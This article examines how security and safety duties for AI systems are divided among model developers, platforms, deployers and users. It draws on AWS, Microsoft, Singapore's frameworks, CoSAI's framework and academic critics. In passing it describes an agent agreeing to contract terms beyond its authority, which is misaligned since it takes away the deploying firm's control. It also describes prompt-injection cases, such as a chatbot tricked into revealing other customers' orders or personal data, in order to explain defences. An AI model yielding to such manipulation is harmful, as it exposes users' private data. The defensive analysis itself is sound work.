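# The shared responsibility model for AI safety: dividing duties among developers, platforms, deployers and users

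## How cloud companies divide security duties, and how the division was extended to AI

The shared responsibility model is a published division of security duties between the company that supplies a computing system and the people who build on it or use it. It comes from cloud computing, where customers rent computers and software from companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft. Since 2023, cloud companies and industry groups have been adapting it to artificial intelligence, and Singapore's 2024 governance framework for generative AI proposed extending it from security to safety in general. The model assigns tasks, such as patching servers and filtering a chatbot's replies, before anything goes wrong. Liability for harm when those tasks fail is a separate legal question.

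### The line between supplier and customer

According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), many early cloud customers believed the vendor was responsible for protecting the data they stored in the cloud, and Amazon had to teach them otherwise.

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the hardware, software, networks and buildings that run its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning its own data, applications, settings and permissions. For example, AWS is at fault if an intruder walks into a data centre, but the customer is at fault if it gives the whole internet permission to read its files.

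The division of duties depends on the product. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents bare machines. AWS gives the example of EC2, its virtual server service. AWS runs the physical machine and the software that splits it into virtual ones, and the customer must install and patch the operating system, maintain every application and configure the firewall. With platform as a service (PaaS), the supplier also runs the operating system and the tools, and the customer brings its code and data. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer gets a finished application and, according to Microsoft, can configure only that. Under every arrangement, Microsoft leaves the customer responsible for data, endpoints (the laptops and phones that connect to the service), accounts and access management.

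AWS also has a category of "shared" controls, for which AWS and the customer each do the same kind of work separately. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure, while the customer patches its own operating systems and applications. Each company also trains its own staff. This separation makes the cloud version fairly easy to state, but it is harder to maintain when the product is an AI model.

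### Four parties, and two kinds of harm

A chart of cloud security duties needs to cover only a supplier and a customer, but an AI system usually involves at least four parties. The model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. The platform provider supplies the computing infrastructure and services that host it. The deployer builds the model into an application or offers that application to others, and the end user asks the questions.

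One company can hold several of these roles or share a role with another company. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word and Outlook, runs on models from OpenAI. Microsoft hosts the models and builds the application, and a business buys the application and offers it to its staff, who are the end users. Microsoft and the business are both deployers, Microsoft of the models and the business of the application.

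The other complication is that security and safety are different. Security means protecting a system and its data against attack. Safety is the wider aim of preventing harm, including harm from a system that nobody attacked. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a chatbot failure of each kind. In one, an attacker uses prompt injection (text that makes a model disregard its operator's instructions) to extract personal data from a connected database. In the other, an airline's chatbot told a customer something that contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The airline case involved no attack, so a firewall would not have prevented it.

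Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* lists security and safety under separate principles. "Privacy and security" means protecting data and models, while "reliability and safety" means that a system works as designed, copes safely with unexpected conditions and resists harmful manipulation. Resisting manipulation is also part of security, so the two definitions overlap.

### The 2023 proposal and Microsoft's three layers

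An early attempt to apply the cloud chart to AI appeared on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, on 28 July 2023. Manral (2023), in *Generative AI*, divided duties under IaaS, PaaS and SaaS between an "AI service provider" and an "AI service user" who builds applications on the provider's services. Under PaaS, for instance, the provider secures the model and its training data, the user secures the application, and each provides some of the prompt filtering.

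Manral's blog post asked for feedback, and parts of it are hard to square with the cloud model it extends. Under IaaS, the provider supplies the infrastructure, but Manral makes the user responsible for securing it, including the physical parts. Under SaaS, the user is responsible for application security and much of the prompt filtering, despite having no direct access to the model. Manral's two names don't cover all the parties involved, so it is unclear whether "user" under SaaS means the software company that built the product or the business that bought it.

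Microsoft has a fuller version, which divides an AI application into three layers:

- The **AI platform** runs the model. Someone has to protect the infrastructure, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour). Someone also has to build a safety system that filters harmful instructions going in and harmful content coming out, with hate speech and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) among the categories.
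- The **AI application** is what the user sees. It can be a plain text box or a complex product that looks up company documents and calls other software. It needs a safety system of its own, which inspects the material that the application adds to the user's prompt and checks every exchange with plugins, data connectors and other AI applications.
- **AI usage** is what people do with the result. The protections are mostly familiar ones: identity and access controls, device security, monitoring, and rules for handling data.

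Security duties "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks". The supplier may also let the customer configure some controls. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the whole application stack, including its safety systems. Customers must still train their users, set usage policies and make sure that someone reviews the outputs and uses them appropriately. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the customer owns the application's design and its safety system, while Microsoft still runs and secures the underlying platform.

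Microsoft puts more weight on user behaviour than a normal cloud responsibility chart would, because a generative model's output depends heavily on what the user types, whereas the designers of older software largely fixed what it could do. It therefore advises customers to rewrite their acceptable-use policies, teach staff how AI tools differ from ordinary software, and warn them about convincing fake text, voices and video. This advice is sensible for an employer, but it fits less well when the end users are members of the public, because a deployer can't require them to take training.

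Microsoft's advice on buying is "Configure before customize". It recommends that an organisation start with finished products like Copilot, move to PaaS only if those don't meet its needs, and build custom models only if it has deep expertise in data science and in AI's security, privacy and ethical problems. Microsoft has an interest in this advice because it sells Copilot, but the advice also follows from the shared responsibility model, because customers take on more duties as they build more, and many are poorly equipped to fulfil them.

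Microsoft's version includes filtering hate speech, which has little to do with protecting a system from attack, so the document has moved from security into safety with little acknowledgment of the change. It still divides duties between only two parties, Microsoft and the customer. OpenAI has no column of its own, and end users are grouped under "customer".

### AWS's five scopes

AWS instead sorts AI projects by how much of the model and its data the customer owns. It introduced a chart for this in October 2023, going by the date in AWS News Feed's *Securing generative AI* (2023). The chart, AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, has five scopes, and in March 2024 AWS's *Securing generative AI* set out who controls what in each.

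| Scope | What the organisation does | AWS's example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lets staff use a public AI service on consumer terms | An employee asks a chatbot for marketing ideas | Its own data |
| 2 | Buys a business application with AI features, under contract | A scheduling tool that drafts meeting agendas | Its own data |
| 3 | Builds an application on another company's model | A support chatbot that uses Anthropic's Claude | The application and its data |
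| 4 | Fine-tunes another company's model, training it further on its own data | A model that summarises patient records | Also the fine-tuning data and the resulting model |
| 5 | Trains a model from scratch | A model for high-quality video | The model, its training data and the application |

For each scope, AWS discusses five disciplines: governance and compliance, legal and privacy matters, risk management, controls, and resilience. A security team can look up its scope and get a usable list of tasks.

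The matrix gives advice to customers but does not list AWS's own duties. It assigns everything else to "the provider", a term that covers more than one company. For example, when customers use a hosted model, AWS's text assigns the task of checking that nobody has tampered with the model's files to "your model provider", while its summary table advises customers to verify whether the "model hosting provider" does it. If the model is Claude and the host is Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from many developers, the first phrase most naturally means Anthropic and the second means AWS.

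CoSAI noted on 26 May 2026 that AWS had published no AI shared responsibility model. As of early December 2026, AWS still appears not to have published one, though it has issued plenty of other guidance. In February 2026, AWS (2026) was still using the scoping matrix and had added another matrix for agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. On 15 May, AWS released an "AI Security Framework", which arranges controls by use case, technical layer and deployment stage but does not divide them among AWS, the model developer and the customer.

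AWS most likely thinks its existing model is sufficient for AI. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the security documentation for its agent service, repeats the general statement's division between security "of the cloud" and security "in the cloud". On this view, an AI application is like anything else a customer puts in the cloud. The position is coherent, but it leaves customers to work out which duties belong to the model developer.

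### One chatbot under four arrangements

Suppose a retailer wants a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions about their orders.

When the retailer buys a finished customer-service product under contract, it falls under AWS's Scope 2. The supplier is responsible for the application, the model and the machines. The retailer decides what data to put in, which permissions its staff get, and what the chatbot is for. It can't install safeguards inside the product, so it must do much of its work before signing the contract. AWS suggests asking whether the supplier will train on the retailer's data or pass it to third parties, and whether it will defend the retailer if the output infringes someone's intellectual property. The retailer should also ask for independent audit reports. Microsoft's requirement that customers review outputs is hard to meet here, because the shopper reads each reply before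 any employee does. The retailer can instead test the chatbot before launch and read samples of its conversations afterwards.

**A hosted model.** Now the retailer writes its own application and sends prompts to a model on a service such as Bedrock (Scope 3). The retailer becomes responsible for application security, which is a major added duty. In AWS's example, a shopper tells the chatbot to pretend she is someone else and list that person's last ten orders. Telling the model to refuse is a weak defence. The application should attach the shopper's verified identity to every request, and the order system should release only her own orders, regardless of the model's output. The retailer should also remove any internal fraud score from a customer record before the record reaches the model. AWS advises builders to assume that prompt injection can succeed and to design their applications to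 limit the damage.

The retailer must also stop outsiders from calling the model directly, limit the rate of requests (each of which usually costs money) and add any content filters its business needs. It usually can't loosen the model supplier's built-in filters. Under AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS is responsible for incidents in the Bedrock service itself, and the customer is responsible for those on its own side.

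The retailer is also responsible for checking where the data goes, which can change. AWS wrote in May 2026 that it had designed Bedrock so that customers' data does not reach model providers. In June, the security research firm Securosis wrote that AWS had broken that deal, and described how it did so as an example of the shared responsibility model failing customers.

**A fine-tuned model.** The retailer trains the hosted model further on its past customer conversations (Scope 4). It now has to choose and clean that data, protect it, and control access to the resulting model. A model has no internal permissions, so once a shopper's address has shaped the weights, the retailer can't set a rule that only that shopper may retrieve it. It also can't delete one person's record on request without removing it from the training data and repeating the training. AWS advises classifying the model at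 the level of the most sensitive data used to train it, and letting only people cleared for that level use it. For a chatbot open to every shopper, this means fine-tuning only on material that every shopper may see. Order details should stay in the database, where the application can look them up one customer at a time.

**An open-weight model on the retailer's own servers.** The retailer downloads a model whose weights anyone can run, and takes over the platform provider's work of securing and patching the machines, keeping the service available, isolating the model from other systems and monitoring for abuse. If the servers are in its own building, it is also responsible for the locks and power supply, which even an IaaS customer leaves to the supplier. It must confirm that the model files come from a trusted source and that nobody has altered them, and scan them for vulnerabilities. It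 also loses any filtering of prompts and replies that a hosting company would have applied, unless it builds its own.

The matrix handles this last arrangement poorly. If the retailer runs the downloaded model without fine-tuning it, the project is still Scope 3, one step below a fine-tuned model on Bedrock, even though the retailer has far more to look after. This is because AWS defines its scopes by who owns the model and the data, and treats hosting as a variation within a scope. Microsoft's three layers show the change more clearly, since the whole platform layer moves to the retailer. The developer remains responsible for the work it did before release, which includes choosing the training data, testing the model and documenting its weaknesses. CoSAI also expects developers to keep publishing the vulnerabilities they find, but the retailer has to notice the warning and install the fix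 when it runs a downloaded model.

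## The case for giving each duty to whoever controls that part of the system

Under Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI, each duty should go to whoever controls the relevant part of the system.

### Singapore's 2024 framework

The proposal takes up two pages of AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, set up the foundation, and the two published a draft on 16 January 2024. The final version came out on 30 May, according to a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, *Singapore’s Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). The framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty under it. RSIS's *Singapore’s Proposal on Global Generative AI Governance* (2024), a commentary on the draft from a Singapore research school, contrasts it with a domestic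 law.

The argument is that model developers, deployers and cloud companies should each take on duties according to how much of the system they control, "so that the able party takes necessary action to protect end-users". For example, a retailer can't retrain Claude, and Anthropic doesn't know which of the retailer's customer records are sensitive, so if either company had the other's duty, the customer would be left unprotected.

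The foundation then calls the cloud companies' early work on AI security "a good start" and proposes a similar approach for "other safety concerns". It says little more about this step, although responsibility can be harder to assign for safety than for security. It's usually clear who should patch an operating system. But when a chatbot gives a shopper a false answer about refunds, the cause might be the model's training, the deployer's instructions, an outdated document that the application looked up, or a mix of these. The framework's introduction lists bias and hallucination (fluent but false output) among the risks of generative AI, but the accountability chapter doesn't assign responsibility for either.

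Duties should also vary with the type of model. A deployer that downloads an open-weight model controls more of the system than a deployer that sends prompts to a closed model, so it should do more. The foundation's only example is that deployers should download models from reputable platforms to reduce the risk of getting a tampered copy, which is a small part of such a deployer's responsibilities.

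Finally, the foundation wants model developers to lead in working out the division, because they know most about their models and how customers deploy them. They surely know most about the models, but their knowledge of deployment is patchier, particularly for open-weight models, because they can't watch what people do with downloaded copies. Developers also have a commercial interest in keeping their own list of duties short. The foundation acknowledges in a footnote that the details of the allocation "are key and will need to be worked out gradually", so in 2024 Singapore had a principle and a suggestion about who should apply it, but no chart showing who had which duties.

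A footnote also gives end users separate responsibilities for how they use AI, such as abiding by the terms of use. Otherwise, the chapter treats them as the people to protect. This follows from the principle of assigning duties by control, since a shopper controls little beyond her own messages.

### Safety nets for what the chart misses

All of this is ex ante allocation, meaning it assigns duties before anything has gone wrong. The foundation expects this approach to miss some problems, because nobody can assign a duty to prevent a problem that nobody has foreseen. The foundation therefore suggests several ex post safety nets, which provide redress after harm.

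One is indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. The foundation notes that developers including Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had begun to cover certain risks, such as third-party copyright claims over their products' output. It takes these promises to mean that developers implicitly accept responsibility for their training data and for how people use their models. That reading seems generous, since a company might offer an indemnity simply to win customers. Copyright cover also mainly helps businesses that a copyright owner might sue, and does nothing for a shopper whose address a chatbot has leaked.

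The foundation also suggests updating the law to make it easier for people to prove that an AI product harmed them, and it cites two EU directives then in preparation. For harms that would still go uncompensated, it raises the possibility of no-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who caused the harm, as some US motor insurance does. The foundation says only that the idea "warrants further study" for AI. That caution is fair, because someone would have to decide who pays the premiums and which harms count.

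The shared responsibility model is easier to defend when an injured person can get compensation without first proving which company neglected its duty, because some gaps in the division of duties are then acceptable.

### What Singapore added for agents

Agents make duties harder to divide because they can issue refunds or delete files. Singapore's minister for digital development announced IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) at Davos on 22 January 2026. The framework is also voluntary. MDDI's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance to organisations.

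The 2024 framework gave model developers the leading role. The 2026 framework addresses deployers, who IMDA says "remain accountable" for what their agents do. It presents suppliers' duties mainly as things deployers should obtain by contract. This shift makes sense because the deployer decides whether an agent can access the payment system.

IMDA's January version had five parties: model developers, suppliers of agent systems, suppliers of the tools that agents use, deployers and end users. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published a revision in May that separates platform suppliers from the companies that build the agent systems.

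The main addition is a division of duties inside the deployer, which the cloud charts treat as a single "customer". Senior managers decide what agents may be used for and what data they may reach. Product teams build, test and monitor them, cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and try to break them, and users follow the policies and report faults. In the revised version, PwC Singapore describes how it did this for a system that drafts sections of internal reports:

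- The owner of the use case confirms that the system meets a legitimate business need, and remains accountable for its responsible use.
- A technology risk team advises on controls and access rights.
- An in-house development team builds the system and watches for changes in the underlying model.
- The staff who use the drafts check them before anyone relies on them.

This division is clear, but it is easy to make because all four roles are within one firm and the output is a first draft.

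IMDA advises deployers to settle terms for security, performance and data protection in their contracts with outside suppliers. It also advises them to ask for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools it has used. If a supplier can't provide these, the deployer should consider building its own system or giving the agent a narrower job. IMDA acknowledges that having many parties involved can diffuse accountability, and it recommends allocating duties more clearly to address this.

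The revised version also says more about end users. Deployers should tell them what an agent can do, what data it can reach and what they are responsible for, and should train employees who use agents in their work. For employees who approve an agent's actions, the revised version suggests tracking how often they overrule the agent and how long they take to decide. Very few refusals, or very quick approvals, may mean that they are approving actions without reviewing them. This check is useful because a company can appoint a reviewer without finding out whether that person reads what they approve.

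### CoSAI's five layers

The framework that CoSAI's governing board approved on 26 May 2026 is much closer to the detailed chart that Singapore left for later. Contributors came from companies including Meta, Anthropic, IBM and Cisco, so the industry has done some of the work Singapore wanted from it. The framework is probably the fullest attempt so far to set out who answers for what in an AI system, although the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue lists more controls. That catalogue, described in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), contains 247 control objectives, maps their ownership and gives guidance to five kinds of organisation. CoSAI puts more weight on the rule for choosing an owner.

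CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers, compared with Microsoft's three. It adds places for industry regulation, data and the model developer. It also splits the deployer's role between the application developer, which builds the product, and the organisation that uses it. An "agentic provider" sells the software for building and running agents.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable party in CoSAI's evidence table |
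|---|---|---|
| AI business and usage | Regulation, company policy, risk decisions, staff training | End user or organisation |
| AI information | Data, privacy, and what agents may retrieve and keep | End user or organisation; model developer |
| AI application | The product, its guardrails and its connections to other software | Application developer; agent supplier |
| AI platform | The infrastructure and services that run the model | Platform provider; model developer |
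| AI model provider | Training data, model testing, documentation, vulnerability notices | Model developer |

The central rule is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity", though several companies can contribute to the work. CoSAI distinguishes the responsible party, which does the work, from the accountable party, which answers for the result. For staff training, for instance, the application developer is responsible and the organisation is accountable.

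In CoSAI's detailed tables, each row has a single accountable party, but some of the choices are odd. For fine-tuning, the application developer is responsible and the model developer is accountable. So if a retailer fine-tuned a hosted model on customer conversations full of home addresses, the model developer would answer for the result even though the retailer chose the data. That is hard to reconcile with Singapore's principle. CoSAI may have been thinking of the fine-tuning service that a model developer supplies, but it doesn't explain its choice.

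### A chatbot that exposes personal data

CoSAI's main worked example is a chatbot that serves a company's customers and has a connection to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past its guardrails, and the chatbot reveals personal data. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties:

- The **model developer** answers for the base model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
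- The **platform provider** answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping each customer's processes separate, which limit how far the damage spreads.
- The **application developer** answers for the guardrails, the checks on incoming text and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
- The **deploying organisation** answers for classifying its data, deciding which of it the chatbot could reach, and having a procedure for incidents.

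The application developer's duties would do the most to prevent this leak because, as with the retailer's order system, access controls outside the model still hold when an attack on the model succeeds.

The boundary between the application developer and the deploying organisation is less clear. If the organisation never classified its data, the developer could say it had no rule to enforce, and the organisation could reply that no competent developer would connect a public chatbot to an entire customer database. CoSAI says both have something to fix. It wants companies to ask which layers' controls failed and who should repair each one, rather than whose fault the leak was.

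That is a good way to organise repairs, but it's less helpful in the first hour, when someone has to decide whether to switch the chatbot off. The deploying organisation presumably decides, since it maintains the incident procedure, but CoSAI doesn't name an owner for detecting or containing this attack. Instead, it offers a sample prompt that a company can give to an AI model, along with the framework, to draw up its own assignments.

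The attacker's text might also arrive in a document the chatbot looks up, such as a product review. CoSAI has a separate table for the kinds of text that reach a model. For hosted platforms, the table lists the customer as accountable for what users type, but lists accountability for retrieved documents as "Shared".

### How accountability moves as autonomy rises

For agents, CoSAI adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation. An L0 system only supplies information, and an L5 system acts across domains with no human review until afterwards.

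| Level | What the human does | CoSAI's example | Who mainly answers for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carries out every action | Search | End user or organisation |
| L1 | Starts each action | Code completion | End user or organisation |
| L2 | Approves the agent's plan | Document drafting | Application developer |
| L3 | Watches the agent work | Automated testing | Application developer |
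| L4 | Handles exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agent supplier |
| L5 | Reviews afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agent supplier |

The idea is that whoever has control should be accountable. A programmer who accepts a suggested line of code makes the decision herself, but when an agent runs all night unsupervised, the outcome depends largely on the limits its builders set. The organisation still decides to run the agent that way, so CoSAI keeps the organisation accountable for the agent's boundaries, the policy on when to call in a human and the means of stopping the agent. At L5, the organisation should also get contract clauses that make the supplier accountable for the agent's decisions.

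L2 seems early to shift accountability for the agent's behaviour to the application developer, because a person still reviews and approves each plan. The developer's job at this level is to build the approval step. If the approval screen is clear and an employee approves a plainly bad plan, the employer had more control over the outcome than the developer did.

CoSAI and IMDA also seem to disagree about who is accountable for an agent's actions. IMDA holds the deployer accountable however autonomous the agent is, while CoSAI shifts much of that accountability to suppliers. The difference hardly matters when one company builds and deploys its own agent. When a deployer buys its agent, the two positions could still be compatible if the deployer answered to the public and then held its suppliers responsible under contract, though neither framework quite describes this arrangement.

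### CoSAI's framework against its own rule

The evidence table names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. This may not break the rule, because the rule applies to each activity or component, and a layer contains many. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, an essay by a security consultant (Chuvala, 2026), makes this point about applications that run on one company's servers and call a model on another's. Keeping the application online and keeping the model available are different activities with different accountable parties, so the rule holds if companies divide the work finely enough.

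The rule is harder to defend at L4 and L5, where CoSAI itself describes "shared accountability" for the agent's behaviour. In a post announcing the framework, CoSAI (2026) gives the example of an agent that negotiates contracts with a financial firm's suppliers. The agent supplier is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's reasoning, the application developer for the limits on what it can agree to, and the firm for setting the business rules and deciding when a human must step in. CoSAI argues that if the agent agrees to terms it had no authority to accept, the firm should already know who owns the failure. But the framework classes agents that negotiate with suppliers as L4, which means two owners for the agent's behaviour and a third for its boundaries. Dividing the duties more finely may not help much, because the failure could come from how the software and the limits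 interact. Chuvala adds that version 1.0 doesn't yet cover accountability between several agents working together.

The framework's main matrix also appears to contain a drafting error. It has one row for the customer and one for the provider in each layer, and every provider entry reads "provider-managed", even where the customer's entry reads "customer-owned". Under CoSAI's definitions, this makes the customer fully accountable for an application that the provider owns and operates. CoSAI probably means that each side looks after its own part, but a contract that copied the matrix would assign responsibility inconsistently.

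CoSAI does not set consequences for failing to meet any of these duties. It leaves penalties, liability and remedies to the law, contracts and company policies, and advises organisations to cover them in supplier agreements. Singapore at least included suggestions for redress when it allocated duties.

The most awkward limitation is the framework's scope. The document's closing disclosures list safety, bias, hallucination and hateful content as outside the coalition's remit. The framework covers some of these anyway. For example, the model developer is accountable for content filtering and is expected to test for bias. Still, the most detailed chart available is officially about security, and the extension to safety that Singapore proposed in 2024 is only partly done.

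### Why it helps to name the owners early

The case for the approach holds even if some cells in CoSAI's chart are wrong, because companies benefit from learning their duties before launch rather than after a leak. A company that knows its duties in advance can hire and budget for them and test whether it can perform them. If it can't, it can buy a simpler product or drop the project.

The approach helps most when work passes from one company to another. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool built on another company's model, and the model's developer releases an update. The developer has tested the model in general, the toolmaker has tested its own software, and the hospital assumes that one of them has checked the tool on patients like its own. Even if each has done its own job competently, the updated tool can reach patients without anyone having checked it for that use. If the three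 fill in a chart of duties with a row for validating model updates, they have to name who is responsible for it. CoSAI gives a similar example of a hospital that has to show regulators who validated a tool and what happened when the underlying model changed.

Companies should also respond to incidents faster. In CoSAI's account of a typical incident, the model developer blames the configuration, the platform provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model, while the fault continues. If the companies have already agreed who repairs what, they can start the repairs while they argue about who pays.

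Even a cell marked "Shared" can be useful if the buyer reads it before signing. It shows where to ask for a clearer promise, which is much easier to do during a negotiation than during a data breach.

These arguments are good but so far lack evidence. CoSAI claims that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing during incidents" and speeds up suppliers' responses, but gives no measurements for either. Its early measures of success include mapping 100% of a company's AI systems to the five layers, which a company could achieve without preventing any leaks. A more informative measure would compare how quickly companies with and without such a chart contain incidents.

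## The case that shared duties leave no one answerable

Making each party responsible for the part of a system it controls works only if that party also knows enough to keep it safe. Researchers who study AI supply chains argue that the party in control often lacks that knowledge. Other critics object to making users responsible for avoiding harm, and a large panel of AI experts put most of the responsibility on developers and governments. Most of these critics would still divide duties, but differently.

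### Control and knowledge in different companies

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Scholars call this the problem of "many hands". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits her argument for machine learning.

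Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that AI services have made the problem harder. Software companies used to build other people's components into products they controlled, but now each supplier often keeps running its own component and sells access to it. For example, one company's service might detect a face in a video, a second's might identify the person, and a third's might raise an alarm. If the second service is less accurate for some groups of people, every application that uses it inherits that flaw, and a customer who notices strange results may struggle to trace their source. The data can also take a different route each time, so the full list of companies involved, which a chart of duties needs in advance, may become clear only afterwards.

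Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what each company can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with in turn, but little beyond that. Assessing risks requires understanding both how the model works and what someone is using it for. Developers can't foresee every use, and their customers usually can't inspect the model, so in many cases nobody knows enough about both to assess the risks reliably.

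Giving a duty to the wrong company can make things worse. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the EU's draft AI Act as it stood in 2023. Under the draft, a business that used an AI service for a purpose the supplier hadn't intended could have become responsible for meeting requirements on how the system was trained and tested. The business would have had no way to comply, while the company that trained the system would have escaped the obligation.

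Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same split in regulated industries. Developers know their models' limitations and common failures, but not how people will use them. The "user", which in this paper is usually a regulated business such as a bank, knows how it will use the system but may not know about flaws that others found earlier in the chain. They give three reasons for this: suppliers keep information confidential, suppliers may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact.

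Risks that arise from how components interact are the hardest to fit into a chart of duties. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep trying when a step fails. A software company connects the model to a tool that resubmits payments when they time out, and a bank links the resulting agent to a payment system that is slow to confirm transfers. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they cause the bank to pay some customers twice. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per activity doesn't settle who answers for this, because the fault comes from the way the activities interact.

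Regulation can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors closely creates evidence that it knew about a risk, while one that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. A responsibility chart could have the same effect if the company that finds a fault automatically becomes responsible for it.

Reed and colleagues would still divide responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm, with the regulated business primarily responsible. Cobbe and colleagues also want accountability to follow who does what for whom, but they don't offer a concrete scheme.

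Companies can share knowledge even when they can't share control, which answers much of the objection. A chart of duties can include telling the next company about known flaws, and CoSAI already makes model developers accountable for documenting them. That won't reveal a risk nobody has noticed, so someone also has to test the assembled system. The deployer is usually the right choice, since it is often the first to have the whole system.

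Some harms will still occur. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the many-hands problem has already prompted arguments for strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault. Strict liability would help the injured person, but the companies would still have to decide who does the testing.

Microsoft funded the project behind Reed and colleagues' paper and has supported Cobbe and Singh's research group. Microsoft sells AI platforms and applications, so it benefits if its customers remain primarily responsible. However, both papers also call for more scrutiny of large suppliers, which Microsoft has less reason to want.

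A bigger weakness is the lack of data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the empirical record of relations between organisations in these chains as relatively underdeveloped. Gaps between companies plausibly cause a lot of harm, but nobody seems to know how much compared with ordinary mistakes inside one company.

### Duties for users

In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (2025), Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado argue that AI companies deflect responsibility by treating harm as a matter of individual behaviour. One of their examples is OpenAI's small disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", which leaves users to verify the answers. They consider this unfair because chatbots write in a confident, persuasive tone, and they cite a finding that AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time.

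Maitra and colleagues make the same complaint about companion apps. Character.ai reminds users that they aren't talking to a real person, and Replika warns that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". They ask why apps that need these warnings are freely available to teenagers, though they don't think the warnings themselves are foolish. In November 2025, they wrote that Replika had not yet introduced an effective age check.

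They also worry about the effect on public debate. They cite research on climate change in which talk of personal responsibility tended to crowd out talk of systemic change, because public attention is limited. Whether the same is true of AI is an open question. They would prefer compensation for harm, product recalls, better design and new laws.

Maitra and colleagues concede that users bear some responsibility. They say they don't mean to excuse individual misuse, and that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for citing false AI-generated information.

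They criticise disclaimers and public shaming rather than responsibility charts, but the objection applies to some charts too. For example, CoSAI's evidence table makes the "end user or organisation" accountable for how people use AI, which puts a member of the public in the same cell as a multinational company.

The best reply is that the control principle, properly applied, gives most users very few duties. A lawyer has the training and tools to check a citation, and a professional duty to do so. A fourteen-year-old using a companion app is in a very different position, and a chart of duties should not group them both as "the user".

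There is also a reason to give users some duties. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim reports on a discussion that AI Singapore, a national AI programme, organised among officials, companies and academics. One concern was that people feel distant from an AI system's controls, and so trust it too much and feel less responsible for how they use it. Clear duties might make them more careful, but those duties should come on top of the company's own safeguards. Maitra and colleagues are right if a company treats a warning to users as a substitute for an age check.

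### Putting most of the burden upstream

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who was responsible for addressing 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to weapons development. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Each expert rated responsibility only for the risks they knew about, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

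Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. The experts rated users as at most moderately responsible, even though they considered users among the most vulnerable. The responsibility of infrastructure providers is less clear. Saeri and colleagues describe it as "comparatively low" in one passage, but elsewhere list these providers with deployers and users as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

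The argument for putting the burden on developers is that one safeguard in a model can reduce many risks. If a developer makes its model refuse to help with cyberattacks, that protection extends to every application built on the model, as long as the safeguard works. Saeri and colleagues argue that a deployer or user would act too late or on too small a scale to address the most severe harms.

These ratings do not match the cloud companies' charts, which barely separate the model developer from other suppliers and give governments no share of the work. One panellist defended leaving governments out, saying that holding them responsible for AI risks is like blaming judges for crimes. On this view, a regulator's job is to make other people address the risk. That seems right for most of the tasks in a chart, such as patching servers, but someone still has to enforce the chart.

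The meaning of "responsible" matters here. Saeri and colleagues defined it as a combination of three things:

- **Obligation:** how far the party should take the lead in addressing the risk.
- **Capability:** whether it has the skills and resources to do so.
- **Causal influence:** how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

The experts gave one rating for all three, so a 5 for developers could mean that they cause the problem, are best able to fix it, or ought to fix it regardless. A company drawing up a chart needs to know which, because a party that caused a problem may no longer be able to fix it. The developer of an open-weight model, for instance, can't update the copies that people have already downloaded.

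Some panellists also disagreed about particular risks. One with experience on the deployer's side held deployers primarily responsible for privacy. The deployer decides what data to collect, which supplier to use, how long to keep records and what to promise users, while the model developer knows little about this. Another said that companies that replace workers with chatbots should look after those workers, just as mine owners or governments, rather than makers of solar cells, should look after coal miners. These good arguments suggest that the right division depends on the risk. A retailer should probably do most of the work to keep addresses out of its chatbot's replies, and a developer should do most to stop its model from helping to build a weapon.

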